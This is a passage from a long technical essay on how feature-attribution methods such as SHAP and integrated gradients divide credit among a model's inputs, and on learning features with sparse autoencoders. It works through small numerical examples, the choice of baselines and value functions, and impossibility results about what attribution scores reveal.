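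The two networks always give the same outputs, so someone who only uses the predictions may have no reason to care which one they have. But the networks respond differently to changes. Switching off the difference neuron in network A makes the output zero for every input, while switching off the product x₁x₂ in network B raises the output at (3, 1) from 4 to 10. A developer who wants to edit a network, or monitor what it computes, needs to know which of the two it is.

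In both networks, F depends only on the difference d, so implementation invariance doesn't prevent a method from reporting this dependence. The method can't report it because the fixed list of features doesn't include d. Only network A computes d in a neuron, so no method that satisfies implementation invariance can report that neuron's role, even if someone adds d to the list.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed the logic of the network, so they didn't claim to have solved this problem. But it is the main problem for people who study the insides of networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

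### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Feature learning changes the definitions of the features. It requires data, an objective that ranks some sets of features above others, and parameters that training can adjust. Kernel SHAP also fits numbers to data, but those numbers are scores for features whose definitions stay fixed.

Individual neurons often make poor features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming languages. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning features to overlapping directions in activation space. This works if only a few features are active at a time, so that they rarely interfere with each other.

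A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. Its data are the activations that a layer of the original network produces for many inputs. An encoder turns each activation vector a into a longer list of latents z, and a decoder tries to rebuild a from z:

z = ReLU(W a + c)

â = D z

Here W and D are tables of weights, c is a list of constants, and â is the rebuilt activation. (Many versions have further constants, which don't matter here.) Training adjusts W, c and D to minimise

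‖a − â‖² + λ × Σⱼ zⱼ

averaged over all the activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the latents, which are never negative, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose that the layer has only two neurons and the autoencoder has three latents. Partway through training, the encoder might be

z₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

z₂ = ReLU(a₂ − 2a₁)

z₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 2)

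and the decoder might multiply the latents by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and add up the results. With λ = 0.1, four activations give:

| Activation | Latents | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
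| (3, 3.5) | 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The first two latents could also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, with values of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. The objective therefore favours using one latent for the whole combination. The encoder's latent values for (3, 3.5) aren't optimal yet. Values of 0.375 for the first latent and 4.375 for the third would rebuild the activation exactly and reduce the loss from 0.55 to 0.475.

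Training then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. The last row has an error of 0.3 in the first neuron and −0.1 in the second. With a step size of 0.01, this one example moves the third latent's direction from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.62, 0.78), after rescaling it to length 1. If the latents stay the same, the squared error for this activation falls from 0.10 to about 0.04. (Without the rescaling, training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the latents smaller.) Many such steps, over many activations, determine what each latent represents.

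### Why the penalty matters

The penalty lets us compare lists. We can't choose between (x₁, x₂) and (d, s) by reconstruction alone, because we can recover either pair exactly from the other. Zhao explains that, more generally, rotating a set of directions can leave the reconstruction unchanged, and that sparsity breaks most of these ties.

Suppose that most of the data are pairs of equal numbers, such as (2, 2). If we describe this pair by x₁ and x₂, the absolute values add up to 2 + 2 = 4. If we use directions of length 1 for the sum and the difference, the total is only about 2.8, because the difference is zero. But if one of the two numbers is usually zero, as in (3, 0), the total is 3 for x₁ and x₂ and about 4.2 for the sum and the difference. Which features are better, in the sense of giving a smaller total, therefore depends on the data.

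This objective also rules out the trick of adding the credit score to its own list of causes. That list did well only because it gave all the attribution to one feature, but a feature that repeats the model's output would usually help little in reconstructing a whole layer's activations.

However, the objective doesn't include the model's output, so a latent can represent something in the activations that the network never uses. Zhao therefore treats latents as proposals that researchers have to test. They look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and try to name what those inputs have in common. They then set the latent to zero, or add its direction to the activations, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the name. For example, if a latent seems to stand for a programming language, adding its direction should make a language model more likely to continue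 a text with code.

The features are not unique either. We can reorder the latents freely, and an autoencoder can't separate two features that always occur together. In the activation (3, 4), for example, the network might represent two separate things, one in each neuron, that happened to occur together, but the penalty would still favour a single latent for both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that such features are underdetermined as mechanisms. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including latents that never activate, duplicated latents, single features that split into several, and features that differ between training runs.

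Supporters of learned features can't offer a uniqueness result like Young's theorem. That is a real disadvantage, since two researchers with the same network may end up with different features. But SHAP's scores are unique only after an analyst has chosen the columns, and two analysts may choose differently. SHAP has no stated objective for that choice, whereas a sparse autoencoder at least has one for learning its features.

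### Concept vectors and self-explaining networks

Sparse autoencoders became prominent only recently, although they build on decades of work in sparse coding. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Two earlier approaches also went beyond the original inputs.

With concept vectors, a person supplies the concept through examples. To find out whether an image network uses stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction that separates them is the concept vector, and the slope of the output along it measures how sensitive a prediction is to stripes. The best-known version of this method is TCAV, which Sarpong and Commey place in a complementary research programme, outside the attribution methods they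 survey. Because a person has to supply the examples, TCAV can't discover a concept that nobody has thought of.

A self-explaining network learns its features while it learns its task. One part computes a small set of features from the input, another computes a weight for each feature, and the output is the sum of the features times their weights. The terms of this sum are the explanation, so a separate attribution method is unnecessary. Training usually includes a penalty that stops the weights from changing abruptly between similar inputs, because otherwise the weights could determine the output by themselves and the features would mean little. The main drawback is that a developer has to build the model this way from the start, and people still have to work out what the learned features mean.

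### Scoring units of any kind

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the framework isn't limited to raw inputs. In Lundberg and Lee's account of LIME, h_x already works with patches of an image instead of single pixels, and with the words in a vocabulary for text. The same function could switch learned features on and off.

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, study language models that help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. They treat the units inside a layer as the simplified input features in Lundberg and Lee's additive form, and they also apply the same attribution methods to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise defines attribution to input words and attribution to concepts in parallel. Both kinds of attribution produce a list of scores, but attribution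 to words identifies which parts of the input mattered, while attribution to concepts identifies which ideas were responsible.

The axioms can also apply to learned features, with a little care. The model being explained is now the part of the network after the chosen layer, and h_x must produce that layer's activations. Lundberg and Lee require h_x to reproduce the actual input when every unit is present. In the example above, all three latents together rebuild (3, 3.5) as (2.7, 3.6), which violates this requirement. One remedy is to treat the leftover (0.3, −0.1) as an extra unit with its own score. A large score would mean that the learned features have missed something that affects the output.

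This reply refutes the claim that SHAP can only score pixels and columns. But it also supports the main point, because the features come from a grammar, a segmentation program or a trained autoencoder, and the axioms only divide the credit among them afterwards. Implementation invariance also becomes weaker. It still holds for the part of the network after the chosen layer, but two networks that give the same output for every input can have different features in that layer and therefore different scores.

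### Rules that people infer from scores

A different reply is that scores can help people find new features even if the method doesn't. Sundararajan and colleagues tried this with a network that reads a question about a table and predicts what type of answer it needs, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Programmers traditionally write rules for this task by hand, based on trigger phrases such as "when" at the start of a question that asks for a date. The researchers applied integrated gradients to the trained network to see whether they could find new rules from the scores.

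The scores mostly agreed with familiar rules, such as treating "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer. They also suggested a new rule, that questions containing "total number" have numerical answers. And they showed that the network mistakenly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. One of the questions asked whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish.

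Pixel scores led to a similar inference. In a network that grades diabetic damage to the retina, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. They were negative in the middle of each lesion and positive around it. Sundararajan and colleagues inferred that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary, which can reasonably be called a new feature because no single pixel is a boundary.

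These examples show that a fixed list of features doesn't prevent discovery. But people had to join "total" and "number" into a phrase and recognize a ring of positive pixels as an edge, which they could do because they already knew about phrases and lesions. The scores also don't show whether the network needs both words together or would respond to either one alone, so the rule is a hypothesis that someone would have to test on new questions.

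The same kind of inference is possible for F = (x₁ − x₂)², if we compare several inputs:

| Input | Scores | Scores per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 and −2 | 2 and −2 |
| (5, 1) | 20 and −4 | 4 and −4 |
| (2, 5) | −6 and 15 | −3 and 3 |

The numbers in the last column are always equal and opposite, which suggests that only the difference matters. With integrated gradients, we can compute the scores for d and s without running the model again. The average slope for d is half the difference between the two average slopes, which is (2 − (−2))/2 = 2 at the input (3, 1). Multiplying this by the change of 2 in d gives d a score of 4. The average slope for s is half the sum of the two slopes, which is zero, so s scores zero. But someone has to think of d first, which is much harder with 10,000 pixels and a feature that has no name than with two features and a simple formula.

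## Does uniqueness survive the choice of what counts as absent?

After choosing the features, an analyst has to decide what counts as the model's output when some of them are absent. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the analyst has to fill them in somehow. This choice determines the value function, which assigns an output to each subset of features. The uniqueness theorems for SHAP take the value function as given, so two analysts who use different value functions can get different scores, even though each set is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its value function.

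*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by removing features. Some set the removed features to zero, some blur them, some replace them with values drawn from data, and some train a separate model for every subset of features.

### Three value functions

The three rules from the loan example have short formulas. Let x be the input, x_S the values of the present features, x′ a baseline and X an input drawn at random from the data, with E for the average:

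Single baseline: v(S) = F(x_S, x′ for the rest)

Marginal: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X for the rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal and conditional rules agree if the features are independent, so the choice between them matters when features are correlated. Correlated features are common in tabular data. For example, older customers tend to have had their accounts for longer.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much the choice matters. Two features, X₁ and X₂, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model is F = x₁, so it never uses the second feature. Its output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 1/2 on average, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to explain.

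| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of X₁** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Score of X₂** | 0 | 1/4 |

The rules differ only when X₂ is present alone. The marginal rule sets X₁ to 0 or 1 at random, so the output averages 1/2. Under the conditional rule, X₂ = 1 implies X₁ = 1, so the output is 1. X₂ then adds 1/2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so the conditional rule gives it half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

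The positive score for X₂ is consistent with Shapley's dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition in the game v. Under the conditional rule, X₂ adds something to the empty coalition, so it is a dummy in F but not in v. The theorem still holds, but the axiom was attractive because a positive score for an unused column seemed like a mistake, and that intuition is about F.

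Symmetry has the same ambiguity. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂, with independent features. X₁ is 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, while X₂ is 2 half the time and otherwise 1. For the input (2, 2), both the marginal and the conditional rule give X₁ a score of 0.1 and X₂ a score of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count such cases as failures of symmetry, because F treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain a departure from the average, and X₂ is further from its average. Their reply seems right, but it again means the axiom applies to v and not to F alone.

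### A uniqueness result for one baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result for Shapley values "meaningless". They are especially critical of the conditional rule when the analyst applies it directly to the training data. If no earlier loan applicant had an income of exactly 60, five years in the job or a debt of 15, the only record that matches the applicant on any of these features is her own. Every coalition except the empty one then has the value 75. The average output is 42, so income, years and debt get 11 points each, although the debt lowered her score.

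The usual remedy is to accept near matches, which requires choosing a tolerance. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches changed the scores again, with no clear reason to prefer either tolerance.

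They also claim that the conditional rule can violate linearity, but their example doesn't really show this. The models are y² and x, the input is (5, 5), and any input with x = 5 also has y = 5. They score only y for the first model and only x for the second, so y gets 22.5 from the first and 0 from the second. For the sum of the models they score both features, and y gets 13.25. If both features are scored for every model, y gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. So linearity holds if the set of scored features and the data stay fixed. The totals differ in their example because they leave out the feature that each separate model doesn't read.

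Sundararajan and Najmi propose using the single-baseline rule, which they call Baseline Shapley, and stating the axioms in terms of F itself. They prove that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. They first shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and the input is not negative. The rest of the proof is like the one for non-decreasing positivity, but uses Friedman and Moulin's theorem instead of Friedman's. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients becomes the only method that satisfies the axioms.

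This is an improvement because a feature the model doesn't read now always gets a score of zero. But the theorem takes the baseline as given, and the scores depend on it. For F = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0, while the baseline (1, 1) gives 0 for both features.

Sundararajan and Najmi present the baseline as a way to state what the explanation is for. Someone refused a loan may want to hear only about things she can change, so the baseline can match her on everything else. If the loan applicant can't change her five years in the job, we can use a baseline with an income of 40, five years in the job and a debt of 10. The model outputs 60 for this baseline, and the remaining 15 points divide into 20 for income, 0 for years and −5 for debt.

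Where no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. This is the marginal rule, and it satisfies the dummy axiom and linearity. We must still choose whether to draw the absent values together, as they occur in the data, or each one separately. For F = x₁x₂ and two features that are always equal, the average output is 1/2 if we draw them together and 1/4 if we draw them separately. The scores at (1, 1) must therefore add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

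### Changing the inputs of a program

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with a distinction from causal inference between seeing that a feature has some value and setting it to that value. If we see that X₂ is 1, we learn that X₁ is 1 too, but if we set the program's second input to 1, we learn nothing about the first input and don't change it.

They separate an applicant's real income from the number in the income field of the program. Real income may affect how long someone stays in a job, but typing a different number into one field doesn't alter the others. The output depends causally on the fields and on nothing else. If we set the fields in S to the applicant's values and leave the others to vary as they usually do, the average output is

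E[F | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X for the rest)]

where "do" marks a value that someone sets instead of observing. The right-hand side is the marginal rule. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how income, tenure and debt affect one another in the world, which makes it unusually easy to apply.

Janzing and colleagues also reverse the usual view of SHAP, which treats the marginal rule as only an approximation to the conditional one. They think the marginal rule is correct, and that researchers who tried to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average better were moving away from the right answer.

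They also tested both rules on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. They ran simulations with three and with ten features, then 1,000 runs on smartphone motion data, using three randomly chosen measurements to predict a fourth. The marginal scores came closer to the true contributions than the conditional scores did. But for a linear model, the marginal rule gives that same product, apart from sampling error. The test therefore shows that the two rules give different scores, but the conditional scores are errors only if we already accept the marginal answer as correct.

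### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs that don't occur. In the example with equal features, it needs the output at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For F = x₁ this is harmless, but consider a second model:

G = 11x₁ − 10x₂

F and G give the same output on every input that occurs, so no test on real data could tell them apart. At (1, 1), the marginal scores for G are 5.5 and −5, compared with 1/2 and 0 for F. The conditional scores are 1/4 for each feature in both models.

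*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with images. Blacking out pixels to remove them creates pictures full of black dots. If a classifier labels such pictures "dog", the scores for a real picture of a dog may depend heavily on how the classifier handles black dots. Slack and colleagues used this weakness in an attack. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, a model can discriminate against real applicants but give unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, so the scores look harmless.

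Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, conclude from such problems that the conditional rule is better. (The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) They offer to compute it either by training a model to fill in absent features realistically or by training a model to predict v(S) directly. Both methods add a second trained model, which can have faults.

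Covert and colleagues also prefer the conditional rule, arguing that only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If F is a forecast, a forecaster who knows only that X₂ = 1 should average over the cases that are still possible, all of which have X₁ = 1. A forecast of 1/2 would ignore that information. This is a strong argument about how to forecast from partial information, but it is less relevant to which fields a program reads, because the forecaster can use X₂ whether or not the program does.

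No other value function could satisfy both sides either. Compare F = x₁ with H = x₂, which also agree on every input that occurs. A method that ignores all other inputs must give F and H the same scores. If unread features always get zero, X₂ gets zero because F doesn't read it, and X₁ gets zero because H doesn't read it. The scores then add up to zero instead of the 1/2 that completeness requires. So a method must give up completeness, use inputs that never occur, or sometimes credit a feature that the model doesn't read.

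*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets features to fixed values, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but averages only over a chosen region, such as where data are dense. This should protect the scores against manipulation outside the region. In the example with equal features, however, the only input in the region with X₂ = 1 is (1, 1), so the scores are again 1/4 and 1/4.

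Whether G's strange scores are a fault depends on how someone plans to use the model. If the features will always be equal, the scores of 5.5 and −5 describe behaviour that nobody will encounter. But if the lender moves to a new city where the features sometimes differ, G will output 11 for an applicant with (1, 0). A developer would want to know that in advance, and the conditional scores don't show it.

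### Baselines for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients doesn't use coalitions, but the baseline raises the same problem. For F = x₁x₂ and the input (2, 1), the output is 2, and four reasonable-looking baselines give:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From (0, 0), the average slope is 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and multiplying by the changes of 2 and 1 gives each feature one point. From (1, 1), only x₁ changes, so it gets the full point. Three of the baselines have an output of zero, so the scores total two points in each case, but one baseline splits the points equally, one gives them all to x₁ and one gives them all to x₂. Choosing a baseline with a neutral output is therefore not enough to determine the scores.

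In integrated gradients, a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because its change from the baseline is zero. It also scores zero in Baseline Shapley, because switching it from absent to present doesn't alter the input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, explain why this can mislead. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With a baseline of all zeros, a common default, blood sugar gets no credit for the warning, even though a reading of 0 would be fatal.

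In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a network that recognises a killer whale, where the black parts of the whale score zero. A baseline of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour. They compared several alternatives: the image farthest from the input within the allowed range, a blurred copy of the input, random noise, and real images from the training data. With noise or real images, they average the scores over many baselines, so that a pixel doesn't lose its score just because it matches one of them.

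They then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Uniform noise and training images did best in most of these tests. Blurred baselines did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test tends to favour the baseline that represents absence in the same way. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

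Integrated gradients, unlike SHAP, also lets a feature be partly absent. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by cutting each feature's change into m equal pieces and treating every piece as a player. In the earlier example with $1 and $3 in two savings accounts and a model that cubes the total, the Shapley values are 19 and 45. If we cut each account in half and add the Shapley values of its two halves, the accounts' scores become 17.5 and 46.5. As the pieces get smaller, these scores approach 16 and 48, the scores from integrated gradients.

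### When one feature causes another

Janzing and colleagues set a program's input fields and ignore how the features affect one another in the world. An applicant who wants to know what a real change would do also needs those effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes them with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, so setting a feature also changes everything downstream of it. The older name "interventional Shapley values" can be confusing because both approaches set values, but it usually refers to the marginal rule.

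For the model F = x₁ and two equal features, the scores now depend on which way the arrow points:

| Assumption | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| a third factor causes both | 1/2 | 0 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| X₂ causes X₁, and causes always join first | 0 | 1/2 |

In the third row, setting X₂ to 1 makes X₁ equal 1 and raises the output, so X₂ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. The last row uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. The data are the same in all four rows, so we can't use them to decide which row is right.

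*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these versions handles causes properly. In its example, X₁ affects the output both directly and through X₂, which also has other sources of variation. The marginal rule misses the effect that passes through X₂. The conditional rule lets X₂ carry information back to X₁, as if an effect could change its cause. Asymmetric values avoid this, but they give X₁ no credit for its interaction with X₂, because X₂ always joins later.

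Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows, rather than the features, as the players. It switches on one arrow at a time, in orders that respect the graph, and averages what each arrow adds. X₁'s direct arrow to the output can come before or after X₂'s, so the two can share credit for an interaction. Sun and colleagues claim that only DAG-SHAP satisfies four properties: scores reflect causal effects, they add up to the departure from the average, causes can share credit with their effects, and each feature gets credit only for its own influence.

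This uniqueness claim also depends on something the analyst must supply, in this case a correct graph. It also changes the meaning of a dummy. Sun and colleagues give zero to a feature that has no influence beyond what its causes pass on to it. If X₂ completely determines X₁, then X₁ must score zero even when the model is F = x₁, which uses no other feature. That is sensible for someone who wants to trace an outcome to its origins, but a programmer would expect the opposite.

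### Stating the question

Stating the question in advance could settle the choice. To find out which inputs the program reads, the marginal rule or a single baseline fits, because an unread input gets zero. To find out what the known values imply about the prediction, the conditional rule fits. A question about the effects of a real change needs a causal graph. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes a similar view and says that the differences between the three are "in no sense normative".

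Suppose a lender's model reads postcodes but not race, and the two are strongly correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the conditional rule may credit a protected feature and mislead an auditor into thinking the model uses it. That is a serious mistake if the law forbids lenders to use race as an input. But the same score could be informative to an auditor who asks whether predictions differ by race, whereas the marginal rule would give race a score of zero. Neither auditor can tell what a score means without knowing which value function produced it.

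Sarpong and Commey extend this point to other attribution methods. They list five choices an analyst may have to make: what absence means, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. SHAP depends mainly on the first two, and integrated gradients on the baseline and the path. For tree models on tabular data, they recommend using the marginal rule by default and also discussing the conditional rule when correlation is built into the data, for example when one column is a function of another.

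They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attributions:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | the model and the output explained; the features and any grouping; the baseline or reference data |
| The method | the value function; the path or the sampling of coalitions; the axioms that hold; the approximation error |
| The evidence | whether scores change when the model or data are randomised; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known failures that may apply |

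A checklist helps explain why attribution methods disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six of these methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error in each. They count a difference in scores as a real disagreement only if all of these match. A checklist doesn't determine which value function to use, though, and a carefully reported score may still measure the wrong thing.

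## Do the scores show what happens when a feature changes?

People who receive a list of scores usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A positive score for income means that the person's actual income raises the model's output relative to the chosen baseline. It does not mean that more income would raise the output further, although it may seem to. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses SHAP to explain predicted risks during surgery, states that with a positive score "the feature generally increases the output of the model". This is correct if it refers to the feature's actual value, but not if it means that a higher value would increase the output further.

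The loan model already shows the difference between a feature's score and the effect of changing that feature. More debt always lowers the output, but an applicant who owes 5 gets a debt score of +5 because she owes less than the baseline of 10. In this case, we can easily recover the correct slope, −1, by dividing her score by the change in debt, −5.

The repair fails when the model curves. Take a model with one feature,

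f(x) = 4x − x²

and compare the input x = 3 with the baseline 0. The output rises from 0 to 3, so completeness requires a score of +3. But the slope is 4 − 2x, which is −2 at x = 3. Raising x from 3 to 3.5 lowers the output from 3 to 1.75. Dividing the score by the change in x gives 1, the average of slopes that fall steadily from 4 to −2 on the way from the baseline to the input.

| Model | Input | Score | Slope at the input |
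|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4x − x² | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 4x − x² | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4x − x² | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The first two rows have the same input, output and score, but their slopes have opposite signs. In the last row, at x = 4, the score is zero, yet the output is more sensitive to x than in any other row. This is a problem for another common reading, that a score of zero means the feature can change arbitrarily without changing the prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives this reading and cites missingness in support, but missingness covers only features that are absent from the input.

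### Guessing a model's behaviour from its scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the trouble extends far beyond this one curve. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to

f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from the baseline distribution. (A single baseline is the case where X always has the same value.) A method is linear, in the sense the theorem needs, if it treats sums of one-feature functions separately. When f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), feature i's score must be the score that gᵢ would get on its own. The usual linearity and dummy axioms together imply this, so integrated gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule both qualify.

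The part about one-feature functions is needed because, without it, a method could give income its slope at the input and give years the rest of the total. The scores would still add up, and the scores for a sum of two models would still be the sums of their scores, yet anyone could read income's slope directly from its score. The dummy axiom rules this method out because years could get a score even from a model that ignores it.

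Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone who tests a hypothesis. She sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two claims about the model near that input, such as "the output rises if income rises a little" and "the output falls". She may use any rule she likes to get from the scores to an answer, including one that tosses a coin. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the models that do rise, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all the models that do fall. (This sensitivity has nothing to do with the two Sensitivity axioms.)

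Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that no rule can do better in this sense:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with different behaviour further away. Functions made of straight-line pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can easily produce those. The second is that the question concerns only a neighbourhood of the input, while the baseline distribution puts some weight outside that neighbourhood.

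### Changing the model far from the input

The proof relies on the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood of the input. We keep 4x − x² for x above 2.5, so the function is unchanged near x = 3. Below 2.5, we replace the curve with a straight line that meets it at x = 2.5 and has the value 3 − s at x = 0. The score at x = 3 is now 3 − (3 − s) = s, and we can choose s freely. The same behaviour near the input is therefore compatible with a score of 3, −3 or 100.

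With several features, we can do this for each one separately and add up the results. Linearity then gives every feature the score we chose. So we can build one model whose output rises with income near the applicant and another whose output falls, both with the same list of scores. A rule that uses only the list must return "rises" with the same probability p for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which is the bound. Knowing the model's output for the applicant wouldn't help either, because the two models can have the same output there, as in the first two rows of the table.

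The "impossibility" in the theorem is about what a person can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The two axioms are compatible, and SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. Both methods also satisfy the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that the model ignores everywhere. The website Live in the Future reports that they can give high importance to "completely irrelevant features", but the theorem concerns features that are irrelevant near the input, such as income once it is well past the level where a lender stops awarding points for it.

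The sign of a score can also mislead in quite narrow classes of models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models axⁿ − x and prove that the sign gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof relies on a baseline that averages zero, which they don't list as a condition.) If the baseline is exactly 0 and x is positive, the score is x(axⁿ⁻¹ − 1) and the slope is naxⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The score is then positive when axⁿ⁻¹ exceeds 1, but the slope is positive when axⁿ⁻¹ exceeds 1/n. Between 1/n and 1, the score is negative while the output is rising. With n = 2, a = 0.75 and x = 1, for example, the score is −0.25 and the slope is 0.5. If axⁿ⁻¹ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the signs disagree a quarter of the time for n = 2, a third of the time for n = 3, and nearly half the time for large n.

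### Tests on trained networks

People don't train networks to match the constructions in proofs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular and three image data sets, trained ten networks on each, and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs. One set of tests covered recourse, meaning changes a person could make to get a better outcome. For this, the user has to infer from the scores which way to move a feature. The other set covered spurious features, where the user has to infer whether the network's output depends on a feature at all near the input.

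SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which focus more on the area around the input, sometimes did better on tabular data. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at slightly altered copies of the input. None of the methods beat random guessing on images. Noise may be one reason. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the gradients of image classifiers are often noisy unless training makes the classifier robust.

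These experiments show that the scores can fail on networks produced by ordinary training, without anyone designing the networks to make them fail. However, the experiments used small networks and only 20 inputs per network, so they don't show how often the scores would mislead someone about a large model.

More recent tests give a more favourable picture of the scores, but they measure something else. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three synthetic tables with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the labels. The networks had four hidden layers, so they were small too. For each prediction, Katakam measured how many of the truly most important features a method placed at the top of its list:

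| Task | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 80% | 69% | 25% |
| a few curved terms | 52% | 44% | 25% |
| interactions | 48% | 46% | 30% |

Both methods found important features much more often than chance would. But Katakam took the absolute value of every score before comparing, so the benchmark can't detect a score with the wrong sign. Katakam also took the correct answers from the formulas that generated the labels rather than from the networks. The networks fitted their noisy training labels perfectly on the two harder tasks, so some of the credit that SHAP gave to irrelevant columns may have been accurate. On two real data sets, Katakam replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages and retrained the network. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount for all five methods compared, including SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME.

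*Signal or noise?* examined deep networks that classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The study relates this to implementation invariance, though networks that perform well don't necessarily have the same output on every input. They can agree on real recordings and differ on the artificial ones between a recording and the baseline, much like the models in the proof. The result suggests that behaviour away from the data can affect scores in deep networks too, although the study didn't test recourse.

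### How bad is the worst case?

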